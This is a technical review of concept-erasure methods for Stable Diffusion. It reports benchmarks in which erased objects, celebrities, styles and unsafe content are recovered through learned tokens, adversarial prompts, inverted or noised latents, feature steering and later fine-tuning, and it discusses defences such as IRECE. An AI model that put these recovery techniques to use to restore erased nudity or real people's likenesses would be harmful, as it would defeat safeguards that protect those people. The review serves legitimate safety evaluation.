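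GroundingDINO, a detector that looks for a named object, checks every picture for the class. The Concept Reproduction Rate (CRR) is the percentage of pictures in which it finds the class, so a successful erasure has a low score.

For the learned-token tests, Weng and colleagues used textual inversion to learn one token from each picture the unerased model had generated from the plain prompts, then put the tokens into the same prompt templates. In the white-box test, they learned each token on the erased model itself. In the black-box test, they learned it on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and transferred it to the erased model.

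The team also ran two harder variants. One used adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and the other was a black-box test with tokens learned from slightly altered reference images.

| Input (CRR in per cent) | Unerased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Black-box tokens | not reported | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
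| Black-box tokens, altered reference images | not reported | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| White-box tokens | not reported | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

With plain prompts, the ESD models generated the erased object in about 40 of every 150 pictures. White-box tokens raised that to about 137, close to the unerased model's 144 with plain prompts. UCE lost almost as much of its effect.

Receler's results varied widely by class around an average of 56.0 per cent. White-box tokens brought back dogs in 138 of 150 pictures, compared with 3 for the plain prompts, and trucks, automobiles and ships all scored above 80 per cent. Birds reached only 18.0 per cent and horses 22.7. Testing Receler on birds alone would therefore make it look much more effective than testing it on dogs.

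Black-box tokens also gave uneven results. On the UCE models, they raised the score for cats from 9.3 to 62.0 per cent but lowered it for airplanes from 36.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without a score for the same tokens on the unerased model, it is hard to tell how much of a low result comes from the erasure and how much from a token that never worked well.

### Which users the two token tests represent

Learning a token on a model requires access to its weights, because textual inversion repeatedly calculates how a small change to the token's vector would alter the model's error. Weng and colleagues call this white-box access "rarely realistic", which is fair for closed services but not for models that anyone can download. Someone who downloads an erased model and personalises it with photographs of a teapot would normally learn the token on that model. The white-box row is therefore the relevant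 one for developers who release their weights.

The black-box test resembles a hosted service that keeps its weights private but accepts uploaded tokens. Users can upload a token that they trained on the public base model or one that someone else shared. ESD, UCE and Receler leave the text encoder unchanged, so the token fits the erased model without conversion.

Some services might offer personalisation by learning a token from a customer's photographs on their own erased model. The customer never sees the weights, but the search for the token still uses them, so the white-box scores are the better guide to what the erasure would let through. The service does, however, see the photographs before it learns the token. If a service accepts only typed text, neither token test applies, and the relevant results are in the table's prompt rows.

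### Why the erased model itself gives higher scores

The gap arises because only white-box learning can respond to the edit. In the two-dimensional example of the UCE edit, a search on the original layer for the old output finds the word's own embedding, which the edit redirects. Only a search on the edited layer finds (10, −9). Similarly, a black-box token reflects how the original model represents an object, and the edit may already cover that representation, whereas white-box learning adjusts the token until it works on the edited weights.

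Huang and colleagues tested the three methods on the same ten classes, also generating 150 pictures per class and checking them with GroundingDINO. Besides plain prompts, they used descriptions written by ChatGPT, many of which avoid the class name, such as an airplane prompt that describes a stealth bomber over a desert. With these descriptions, the erased class appeared in 39.9 per cent of pictures for ESD, 42.4 per cent for UCE and 17.6 per cent for Receler. With the black-box tokens, the figures were 41.2, 35.7 and 12.4 per cent. The experiments are separate, but the similar results suggest that a token from the original model is about as difficult for these edits to handle as a typed paraphrase.

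ESD and UCE have higher scores, however, when the reference images are altered. Weng and colleagues think this is because the tokens' meaning drifts further from the text that the edit covers. An operator who accepts uploaded tokens therefore can't treat the ordinary black-box score as an upper limit.

The altered images had little effect on Receler, and its ordinary black-box score was below its score for plain prompts. Receler is trained to resist adversarial vectors, and this resistance appears to carry over to tokens learned elsewhere. But white-box tokens raised its score from 15.0 to 56.0 per cent.

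One likely reason is that Receler's training searched only for vectors that restore the original model's response to the concept's name. P4D, an adversarial prompting tool, has much the same aim. Huang and colleagues found that P4D prompts brought back the erased classes in only 13.7 per cent of pictures on Receler, compared with 48.1 per cent on ESD and 53.8 per cent on UCE. Textual inversion instead looks for a vector that reproduces a picture, and that vector need not resemble any from Receler's training.

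Timing may also matter. Receler's erasers can adapt to what the search finds during training, but they are fixed once the model is released, so they can't adapt to a token someone learns later. The benchmark does not separate the two explanations. Separating them would require a version of Receler that trains against tokens learned from pictures.

### Starting noise that already contains a picture

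M-ErasureBench also tests a way to recover an erased concept without a new token. Some samplers add no randomness after the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always produce the same picture. A program can therefore run the procedure backwards from an existing picture to estimate the noise that would produce it. The benchmark does this with a method called DDIM inversion, and the estimated noise is called an inverted latent. Editing tools use inverted latents to change part of a photograph while keeping its layout. If the picture shows the erased concept, the concept is present in the starting noise, where a prompt filter would not check for it and an edit to the text layers would not remove it.

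As before, the white-box test does the inversion on the erased model and the black-box test does it on the original. With an empty prompt, white-box latents gave a CRR of 92.9 per cent for ESD, 94.9 for UCE and 94.4 for Receler. Black-box latents gave 57.3, 95.2 and 79.0. UCE probably scores nearly the same in both tests because it edits the embeddings of particular words, which changes little about how the model handles an empty prompt.

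The latents need not come from the same version of Stable Diffusion as the erased model. Weng and colleagues also computed latents on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used them on the erased 1.4 models with an empty prompt, which gave 89.9 per cent for ESD, 78.1 for UCE and 90.5 for Receler. The scores for ESD and Receler were higher than in the ordinary black-box test, but UCE's fell from 95.2, although Weng and colleagues describe the scores as consistently higher.

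These figures are the highest in the benchmark, but they are weaker evidence that erasure failed than the token results are. The latent comes from a picture of a truck, for example, and with an empty prompt the model mostly reconstructs that picture, which the user already had. A score above 90 per cent may therefore reflect an accurate inversion more than a failed erasure. Tests in which the prompt names the erased class give better evidence, because the name should trigger the edit. In those tests, white-box latents still gave 57.5 per cent for ESD, 91.2 for UCE and 59.7 for Receler.

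Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, dealt with the reconstruction problem by adding a comparison that M-ErasureBench lacks. They inverted pictures of six concepts on models from nine erasure methods, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and did the same with ordinary pictures that don't contain the concept. If an erased model could draw a church only from very unusual noise, its church latents should be much less likely, under the normal distribution from which the model draws its noise, than the latents of ordinary pictures. They express this as a ratio:

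$$d(E,R)=\frac{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(E),\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}{\text{EMD}\big(\text{NLL}(R),\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}$$

$E$ contains the latents of pictures with the erased concept, $R$ contains those of ordinary pictures, and $\mathcal{N}$ is real random noise. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable a latent is, and EMD measures the distance between two distributions of these values. A ratio near 1 means the model treats the erased concept much like anything else, and a high ratio suggests successful erasure. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and the two sets of latents overlapped even in that case. Many ratios were close to that of the unerased model.

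This is better evidence that the models can still render the concepts, but it doesn't mean that users will come across them by chance. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so random draws may never land near a particular latent, even if it is as likely as any other. People who use inversion normally start with a picture of the concept, so the practical concern is mainly image editing. Inversion isn't the only way to choose the noise. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that an optimised starting latent can reactivate erased concepts with the prompt unchanged.

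### IRECE, a repair during generation

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). It needs no retraining and intervenes once while the erased model is generating a picture. In their experiments, this happens about a fifth of the way through, when the layout has begun to form.

At that step, IRECE takes the half-formed latent $x_t$ and computes cross-attention maps for the name of the erased concept, whatever the user's prompt was. Each map shows how strongly the places in the picture respond to that name. Because the layers produce maps of different sizes, IRECE enlarges them to a common size and adds them into one map $A$. It then marks every place where the total reaches a threshold $\tau$:

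$$M(i,j)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(i,j)\ge\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Next, it replaces the marked region with fresh random noise $\xi_t$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$x_t^*=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The erased model continues from $x_t^*$ under the user's prompt. If the latent came from a photograph of a truck on a road, the part showing the truck becomes noise while the road remains, and the model fills the gap with something that suits the surroundings.

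IRECE's timing and threshold both involve trade-offs. Acting too early disturbs the whole composition, while acting too late leaves too few steps to blend in the new content. A low threshold removes neighbouring objects along with the concept, while a high one leaves traces of it.

The table shows the CRR for inverted latents with and without IRECE. The scores without IRECE come from the main latent tests, and the scores with it are averages over the ten classes.

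| Erasure method | Empty prompt, white-box | Empty prompt, black-box | Class named, white-box | Class named, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 → 35.1 | 57.3 → 29.0 | 57.5 → 44.2 | 39.5 → 32.1 |
| UCE | 94.9 → 54.5 | 95.2 → 54.7 | 91.2 → 47.5 | 34.7 → 25.7 |
| Receler | 94.4 → 42.2 | 79.0 → 37.9 | unclear | 28.0 → 22.2 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 40%", but for white-box latents with an empty prompt, the three reductions range from 40 percentage points to nearly 58, with the largest for ESD. Receler's 22.2 in the table is approximate because the supplement by Weng and colleagues appears to contain a copying error. It gives Receler the same scores as UCE for frogs, horses and ships, both with and without IRECE, and the scores without IRECE differ from those in an earlier table. The ships score underlying the 22.2 also matches UCE's exactly. Automobiles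 remained difficult throughout. On the ESD models with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced their score only from 98.0 to 62.7 per cent.

All of these results are for inverted latents. Weng and colleagues publish no score for IRECE with learned tokens, so the large reductions are not direct evidence of how IRECE would affect the 91.1 per cent that white-box tokens reached on ESD.

IRECE could be expected to have some effect, because it examines the forming picture for the concept, and a truck that came from a token may well show up in the attention maps for the word "truck". But after IRECE has replaced the truck with noise, a prompt with the token, unlike an empty prompt, keeps steering the image towards a truck in every remaining step. The nearest available comparison is the scores for prompts that name the class, where the reductions were mostly smaller. They were between about 6 and 9 points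 with black-box latents, although UCE's white-box score fell by almost 44 points.

IRECE also still needs a name for each erased concept. In the black-box tests, it takes its attention maps from the original model, so an operator would have to run an unerased copy alongside the erased one. A user who downloads the model could leave the module out, as with any filter separate from the weights.

### How far the scores can be trusted

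Detector errors are unlikely to explain the main result. Suppose GroundingDINO finds the object in a share $s$ of the pictures that contain it and raises a false alarm in a share $f$ of those that don't. A true rate $p$ then produces the measured rate

$$m=sp+f(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

With illustrative values of 96 per cent for $s$ and 10 per cent for $f$, ESD's 26.5 per cent for plain prompts would correspond to a true rate of about 19 per cent, and its 91.1 per cent for white-box tokens to about 94 per cent. The true gap would therefore be wider than the published gap. The detector could create a false gap only if its error rates differed between the two sets of pictures.

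Small differences between methods are less reliable. In the plain-prompt test by Huang and colleagues, the unerased model scored 96.1 per cent, the same as in M-ErasureBench, and Receler scored 14.9. But ESD scored 17.1, level with UCE, instead of the 26.5 it scored in M-ErasureBench. Huang and colleagues used only one of the five prompt templates, which may account for part of the difference. A nine-point gap between repeated tests can change how methods rank, but it is too small to explain a 65-point rise.

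The reference images are less realistic than the rest of the design. People usually learn a token from three to five photographs of something they own, but M-ErasureBench learns each token from a single picture generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model could therefore already draw the subject, which probably makes the token easier to learn. A single picture also gives textual inversion no way to separate the object from its background. This might raise or lower the CRR, and only a test with users' own photographs would show which.

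Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion works much worse for concepts that are poorly represented in the training data. High white-box scores are therefore more likely to show that knowledge survived the erasure than that a free search for tokens can produce objects the model never learned.

The CRR also doesn't measure how erasure affects other content, so a model that drew only noise would score zero. In separate measurements by Huang and colleagues, the detector found the requested object in 82.1 per cent of Receler's pictures of the nine other classes, compared with 81.6 for UCE, 75.9 for ESD and 87.9 for the unerased model. Receler's better resistance to tokens therefore doesn't seem to come from general damage to the model. However, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that DUO and STEREO, two methods designed for adversarial robustness,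 preserve other content considerably less well.

Everyday objects are convenient because a detector can recognise them, but they aren't what most developers want to erase. The CRR counts a truck as reproduced if any truck appears. It can't measure how closely an image resembles a private person or an illustrator's style, which is what matters in those cases. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) criticise research on concept erasure more generally in *EMMA* for testing few concepts with overly simple and direct prompts. The five templates in M-ErasureBench are open to the same criticism.

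The results also come from a single base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), which includes learned tokens among its tests, still uses it. Newer transformer models feed text into image generation through different layers, so the scores for ESD and UCE can't be assumed to apply to them. *TEA* (2026) extends erasure to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, but its robustness tests use adversarial prompts, not learned tokens.

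## Testing whether an erased concept is still in the weights

The high scores for learned tokens in M-ErasureBench have two possible explanations. The edit may have cut the link from the word "truck" to the model's ability to draw trucks and left the ability intact. Or it may have damaged the ability, and the search for a token may have rebuilt trucks from other things the model can draw. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) put seven erasure methods through several different tests to find out how thoroughly an edit removes a concept, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

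### Steering away from a concept or removing it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an edit can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt guides generation, so the model avoids a concept it can still generate. Destruction-based removal leaves that guidance unchanged and makes the model less likely to produce the concept under any prompt, or unable to produce it at all.

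Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the model draws picture $x$ without a prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ measures how well the prompt $c$ fits that picture. Avoidance changes $p(c\mid x)$, while removal lowers $p(x)$ for every picture of the concept.

Suppose a model without a prompt draws teapots 2 per cent of the time, kettles 3 per cent and other things 95 per cent. The word "teapot" has a fit of 0.9 with teapots, 0.05 with kettles and zero with everything else. Multiplying each frequency by its fit gives 0.018 for teapots and 0.0015 for kettles. Teapots make up 92 per cent of the total, so when prompted with the word, the model draws teapots in 92 per cent of pictures and kettles in the rest.

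An avoidance edit might make the word fit everything equally well. The prompt then has no effect, and the model draws its usual mixture, with teapots in 2 per cent of pictures. A learned token that fits teapots as well as the word once did would bring them back to 92 per cent of pictures. A removal edit instead lowers the teapots' share of the usual mixture from 2 per cent to zero. The word then produces only kettles, and no token can recover the teapots, because that share is zero whatever the prompt.

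Real edits can do some of each, and nobody can read directly from the weights the probability $p(x)$ that a model assigns to all pictures of teapots. Lu and colleagues therefore had to infer the mechanism from the images the edited models generated.

### The methods and the measurements

Four of the seven methods were UCE, RECE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The other three were gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO.

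Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the denoiser's error on 500 pictures of the concept, all generated by the original model. Too much of this damages the whole model, so training stopped after 60 steps, and after only 10 for two of the objects.

Task vectors reach a similar end by subtraction. The developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the concept, so that it draws the concept more readily, and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

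$$\theta_{erased}=\theta^*-\alpha\,(\theta_{tuned}-\theta^*)$$

Lu and colleagues used $\alpha=1.75$, so if fine-tuning raises a weight from 2.00 to 2.04, that weight in the erased model is 2.00 − 1.75 × 0.04 = 1.93. The formula doesn't include a prompt, although the fine-tuning may use captions.

STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model to erase the concept robustly without losing the other concepts it can generate. Like Receler, it prepares the model for inputs other than the concept's name.

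The team erased ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. The objects were an English springer spaniel, an airliner, a garbage truck, a parachute, a cassette player, a chainsaw, a tench (a fish), a French horn, a golf ball and a church. The styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

An image classifier judged whether each picture showed the erased object. The unedited model scored 78.0 per cent, which serves as a rough ceiling. According to the paper's appendix, the accuracy figures cover only objects, and the team assessed art styles by CLIP similarity between the picture and the artist's name.

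### Learned tokens and the cost of resisting them

In the learned-token test, which is white-box, the team ran textual inversion on each erased model with 100 pictures of the concept. They also used UnlearnDiffAtk to search for adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the team had not erased.

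| Method | Concept's name | Learned token | Adversarial prompt | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful in the first column. With a learned token, however, the UCE models drew the erased object nearly as often as the unedited model did. The gap between adversarial prompts and learned tokens is widest for RECE, where the prompts succeeded in 7.2 per cent of cases and the tokens in 58.2 per cent. A developer who tested RECE with adversarial prompts alone would badly overrate it. For task vectors and gradient ascent, adversarial prompts succeeded more often than learned tokens.

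The three methods that resisted tokens did more damage to other concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognised only about half of the unrelated concepts, compared with more than 70 per cent after the four methods that tokens defeated. Avoidance can do less damage because it changes little beyond what a word does. Removal has to change weights that the model also uses for other things. The weights that draw the wheels and flat panels of a garbage truck, for example, probably help to draw buses too. Lu and colleagues suggest that these more aggressive changes distort nearby concepts, though they did not test a mechanism.

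General damage to the model does not fully explain the low token scores. After gradient ascent, accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2, about two-thirds of the unedited model's 78.0. With UCE, tokens recovered the erased concept in 71.2 per cent of pictures. If gradient ascent had only weakened every concept by a third, tokens might still have recovered the erased one in about 48 per cent. They recovered it in 0.6 per cent, so the damage was mostly to the erased concept.

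Methods with the same resistance also differ in how much they damage unrelated concepts. Task vectors and STEREO have almost identical token scores, but task vectors preserved unrelated concepts better by nearly eight points. Whether the damage is acceptable depends on how people will use the model. A service that accepts only typed prompts gains little from a method that cuts the model's accuracy on other objects by a third, but a developer who releases the weights may gain a lot.

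### Tests that supply part of the picture

A low score for learned tokens may mean that the concept is gone, or only that the search did not find it. Lu and colleagues therefore added tests that do not involve searching for an input.

In one test, called partial completion, the original model generates the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps of a picture from the concept's name, and the erased model finishes it. The noisy latent passed between them already holds the beginnings of a layout.

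| Method | After 5 steps by the original model | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| STEREO | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Task vectors | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The figure for STEREO rises from 3.2 to 21.2 per cent with the longer start, although the method looked as resistant as task vectors in the token test. The rise is far larger than the reported standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.2 points. The 10-step figures come from the paper's preprint.

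The row for gradient ascent counts against the objection that the original model had already drawn the object and STEREO's model merely tidied it up. Gradient ascent damaged unrelated concepts about as much as STEREO did, and its models were given the same kind of half-formed picture to finish, but they produced a recognisable object in only 3.2 per cent of cases. So the weights that finish the picture must also contribute something. The comparison isn't perfect, because gradient ascent trains a model to be wrong about pictures of the concept, and may push a half-formed church away from being a church. A model that had never learned about churches might do better than 3.2 per cent.

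The inpainting test is less informative. The model has to fill a square hole in the middle of a finished picture of the concept. All seven methods scored between 61.7 and 69.1 per cent, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model. But the classifier judged the whole picture, and the hole covered only 19 per cent of it (225 by 225 pixels out of 512 by 512), so most of the airliner or church was already there before the erased model added anything. Scoring the same pictures with the hole filled in grey would show how much the models added.

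Measuring CLIP similarity only inside the hole avoids this problem. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u scored lower, and so better, than task vectors and gradient ascent, even though tokens defeated it in a third of cases. The standard deviations are around 3 points, so the order is uncertain. Lu and colleagues also show the task-vector model filling in a recognisable *Starry Night*, which they take as a sign that it still has Van Gogh's style. The model may equally have continued the swirls visible at the edge of the hole.

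### Adding noise and looking at what takes the concept's place

Unlike partial completion and inpainting, the added-noise test gives the erased model no visual information about the concept. It uses the concept's ordinary name as the prompt and adds extra random noise to the latent after each step, so that generation can move further from the path set by the edit. The erased object appeared in 30.7 per cent of pictures for ESD-x, 27.7 for ESD-u, 21.9 for UCE, 13.0 for RECE, 11.0 for task vectors, 2.7 for gradient ascent and 1.1 for STEREO.

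These figures need a discount. For each prompt the team made 24 attempts with different amounts of noise, and CLIP picked the one closest to the concept. Picking the best of 24 raises the score even if the noise does nothing. ESD-x drew the object in 3.6 per cent of pictures with plain prompts, and if attempts were independent, at least one in 24 would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.036)^{24}\approx 0.59.$$

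The successes probably cluster in a few easily recovered objects, which would reduce the effect of selection. Selection could still account for much of the 30.7 per cent.

A result in the appendix may matter more to ordinary users, because samplers are a routine option in image software. The erased concepts appeared close to 0 per cent of the time with the usual sampler for these models, which adds no randomness after the starting noise. With a common variant that adds randomness during sampling, the rates were 13.8 per cent for ESD-u, 20.6 for ESD-x and 18.3 for UCE. The team's stronger noise raised the UCE rate by less than four further points. An erasure result obtained with one sampler may therefore not carry over to another.

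Noise sometimes recovered the erased concept when both searches for an input had failed. The examples, all pictures of churches, come from models erased with methods such as gradient ascent and STEREO according to the preprint, but the project page for the final version indicates UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. They are individual examples, and the averages for gradient ascent and STEREO stayed very low.

The final version adds a test with a small classifier that the team trained to recognise the concept in a noisy latent. At each step of generation, the classifier's gradient is used to shift the latent towards a higher score for the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. This evidence is harder to interpret than the noise result because the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, and its gradient adds that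 information to the latent.

In their last test, Lu and colleagues looked at what the models generate in place of the erased concept. In the teapot example, avoidance gave a mixture of unrelated pictures and removal gave kettles every time. They found a similar contrast when they varied the strength of each edit and generated 25 pictures per concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce a consistent substitute, while ESD-x and ESD-u produced varied ones. The CLIP scores for plain prompts partly fit this contrast. Gradient ascent's pictures were the closest to the erased concept, at 24.3, but the classifier almost never recognised it in them, as one would expect if a similar concept had replaced it. STEREO's were the furthest away, at 19.6, which doesn't look like the kettle pattern. The team concedes that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute. This can happen with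 UCE because its developer may choose the substitute.

Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Two quite different tests, tokens and partial completion, support that conclusion for UCE, ESD-x and RECE. Gradient ascent is the method most likely to have removed the concept. STEREO and task vectors are harder to classify because each did well on some tests and worse on others.

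### What a recovered picture proves

The main argument that an erased concept is still in the weights is that textual inversion does not change them. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it learns only a token, which is a vector of 768 numbers. The latent for one picture has 16,384 numbers, so the 100 pictures used to learn each token have about 1.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many as the token. The token also has to work from any starting noise and produce a new picture each time. The vector can hardly hold all the details of a French horn, such as its shape, the way brass reflects light and the place where the tubes meet, so they must come from the frozen weights.

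This is good evidence that the model can draw French horns, but it doesn't show that the model still has its original concept of one. Textual inversion is designed to reproduce things the model has never seen. A user's hand-painted teapot wasn't in the training data, but a token can still produce something like it by combining shapes, colours and patterns that were. Similarly, even if an edit destroyed a model's representation of garbage trucks, a token might produce a passable garbage truck by combining lorries, skips and the colour green. A surviving concept and a rebuilt one are equally bad for someone who wants to stop the pictures, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether an erasure method removes anything.

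The obvious control is to learn tokens for objects known to be absent from the model's training data and count how often it draws them recognisably. The rate would probably be low, since textual inversion did much worse on rare concepts in the tests by Pham and colleagues. A stricter control is a model trained from the start without the concept and tested the same way. Retraining Stable Diffusion for each concept would be far too expensive, but a small model trained on a limited set of pictures would be enough to check the inference.

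Such a control would set a floor. If tokens reach a rate $a_{never}$ on a model that never learned the concept, $a_{orig}$ on the unedited model and $a_{erased}$ after the edit, a rough estimate of how much of the concept survived is

$$\frac{a_{erased}-a_{never}}{a_{orig}-a_{never}}.$$

If 78.0 per cent stands in for the unedited model and the floor is an invented 10 per cent, UCE would have kept 90 per cent and ESD-u 32 per cent. Raising the floor to 30 per cent would reduce UCE only to 86 per cent, but ESD-u to 4 per cent. The missing control therefore hardly affects the finding for UCE but almost entirely determines the one for ESD-u. Task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent would fall below either floor, so their token scores are no evidence that anything survived.

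This problem is worse for tests that change the weights, such as Liu and Zhang's fine-tuning, because training a model on pictures of a concept can also teach it the concept again.

### Evidence from starting noise and from inside the network

Rusanovsky and colleagues come closer to having a control in their work on starting latents, because they compare erased concepts with ordinary pictures. They often found that the latents for the two were about equally probable. They also found that several latents, far apart from each other, lead to the same picture of an erased concept, so a defence that blocked one of them would leave others.

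But like the token test, the comparison lacks a control using objects the model never encountered. If inversion finds a fairly probable latent for almost any natural picture, the probabilities could be equal even if the concept had really been removed.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examine the inside of the denoiser with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The team trains these on the original model only, then runs the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. A feature that responds more to "cat" than to "dog" is related to cats.

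The audit team measures how much of each feature's contrast between the two prompts survives the edit. If a feature differs by 2.0 between the prompts in the original model and by 0.5 in the erased one, a quarter has survived. The team picks a few dozen features that were strongly tied to the concept and suppressed by the edit. During generation, they add the features' original contrast back into the erased model's activity, in the same form for every prompt. They then check whether the concept returns in scenes not used to choose the features. As a control, they add the same values to randomly chosen features.

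The study covers six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 of the 78 combinations qualified for the audit. Across four objects (cat, bicycle, truck and fire hydrant), the detector found the concept in an average of 84.8 per cent of pictures for ESD-x, 82.5 per cent for UCE and 51.8 per cent for ESD-u. ESD-u was also the lowest of the three in the token test. Nudity returned in 48 to 77 per cent of pictures across the five methods audited for it. The random features scored 9 per cent or less in all but two combinations, one of which, bicycles with the SDErasure method, reached 44 per cent.

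Styles and copyrighted characters mostly did not return. Monet's style stayed at zero for all six methods, Van Gogh's reached at most 15 per cent and Pikachu reached at most 25 per cent. Seurat's dotted style was an exception, at 55 to 94 per cent. Some of the low rates may be due to the detectors, which recognised Monet in only 47 per cent of the original model's pictures.

The random control shows that a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to bring a cat back. But the added direction comes from a model that can draw cats, so the direction itself may supply the cat. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the erased models still respond to such a direction. They add that some of the pictures counted as recoveries show only textures or parts of the concept. Their main results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they tried two ways of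 choosing where to intervene and reported the one that did better on the test pictures.

The low figures for styles apply only to one direction per concept, at the strengths the team tried. Training a token or an adapter on a painter's work searches much more widely.

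## Erased concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can bring back an erased concept even when the training has an unrelated aim, such as adapting the model to product photographs or a house style. This effect is known as resurgence. The tests described so far were deliberate attempts to recover an erased concept, through a learned token, chosen noise or a direction added inside the network, but most people who fine-tune a downloaded model have other aims.

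Resurgence also gives clearer evidence of what an edit leaves in the weights. If a concept returns after training on pictures that don't contain it, the model must have kept some ability to draw it, because the pictures can't have supplied it. If the model quickly learns the concept from pictures that do show it, they may have taught it again, so the result needs to be compared with a model that never knew the concept, as in the learned-token tests.

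### Training on pictures of other celebrities

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of ten other celebrities. Their main example uses MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), a method designed to remove many concepts together.

MACE works in two stages. The first deals with the traces a name leaves in the encoder's vectors for surrounding words, such as "portrait" in "a portrait of Jennifer Aniston". It recalculates the cross-attention weights with a formula, much as UCE does, and aims to make those words produce the output they would have next to a more general term, as in "a portrait of a person". The second stage trains LoRA adapters that suppress the attention linked to the concept in the picture.

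For the later training, the team used 25 pictures of each of the ten celebrities, none of whom was among the erased 100. They then prompted the model with the erased names and ran the resulting pictures through the Giphy Celebrity Detector, an open-source classifier. The score is the percentage of pictures in which the detector's top prediction is the person named in the prompt. Earlier work found the detector more than 99 per cent accurate on celebrity pictures from the same base model.

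The MACE model scored 4.2 per cent before the extra training and 39.1 per cent after it, averaged over three runs. Pictures of Amy Winehouse, one of the ten, contain no information about Jennifer Aniston's face. A general improvement in drawing faces can't explain the rise either, because the score depends on the detector identifying the right person. The model must have kept information about these people's faces and some connection to their names.

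In an appendix, Suriyakumar and colleagues vary the amount of training for a MACE model with ten erased celebrities. They report 16 per cent resurgence with 50 pictures and the usual 1,000 training steps, and 12 per cent with 250 pictures and only 20 steps. More pictures or more steps gave more resurgence. Fifty pictures is a large training set for a hobbyist, though small for a company. The paper doesn't specify whether the percentages are detector scores after training or increases over the scores before it. If they are scores after training and the model started near 4 per cent, as it did with 100 celebrities, the increases were only about 12 and 8 points.

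### Other methods and other concepts

The study covers six more erasure methods. ESD and UCE also appeared in the earlier tests. SDD and EraseDiff, like ESD, fine-tune the model so that it stops following prompts for the concept. SalUn and SHS first identify the weights that matter most for the concept, then fine-tune those.

Three more erasure tasks each use their own training pictures and detector. One removes Iron Man and then trains on other fictional characters, such as Gandalf and Daffy Duck. Another removes automobiles, ships and birds and then trains on unrelated subjects such as trout, bees and roses. The last removes hate, self-harm, violence and harassment and then trains on pictures from prompts that the Q16 classifier had never flagged in ten attempts.

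The table gives the percentage of pictures that showed the erased concept before and after the extra training.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | not reported |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
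| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

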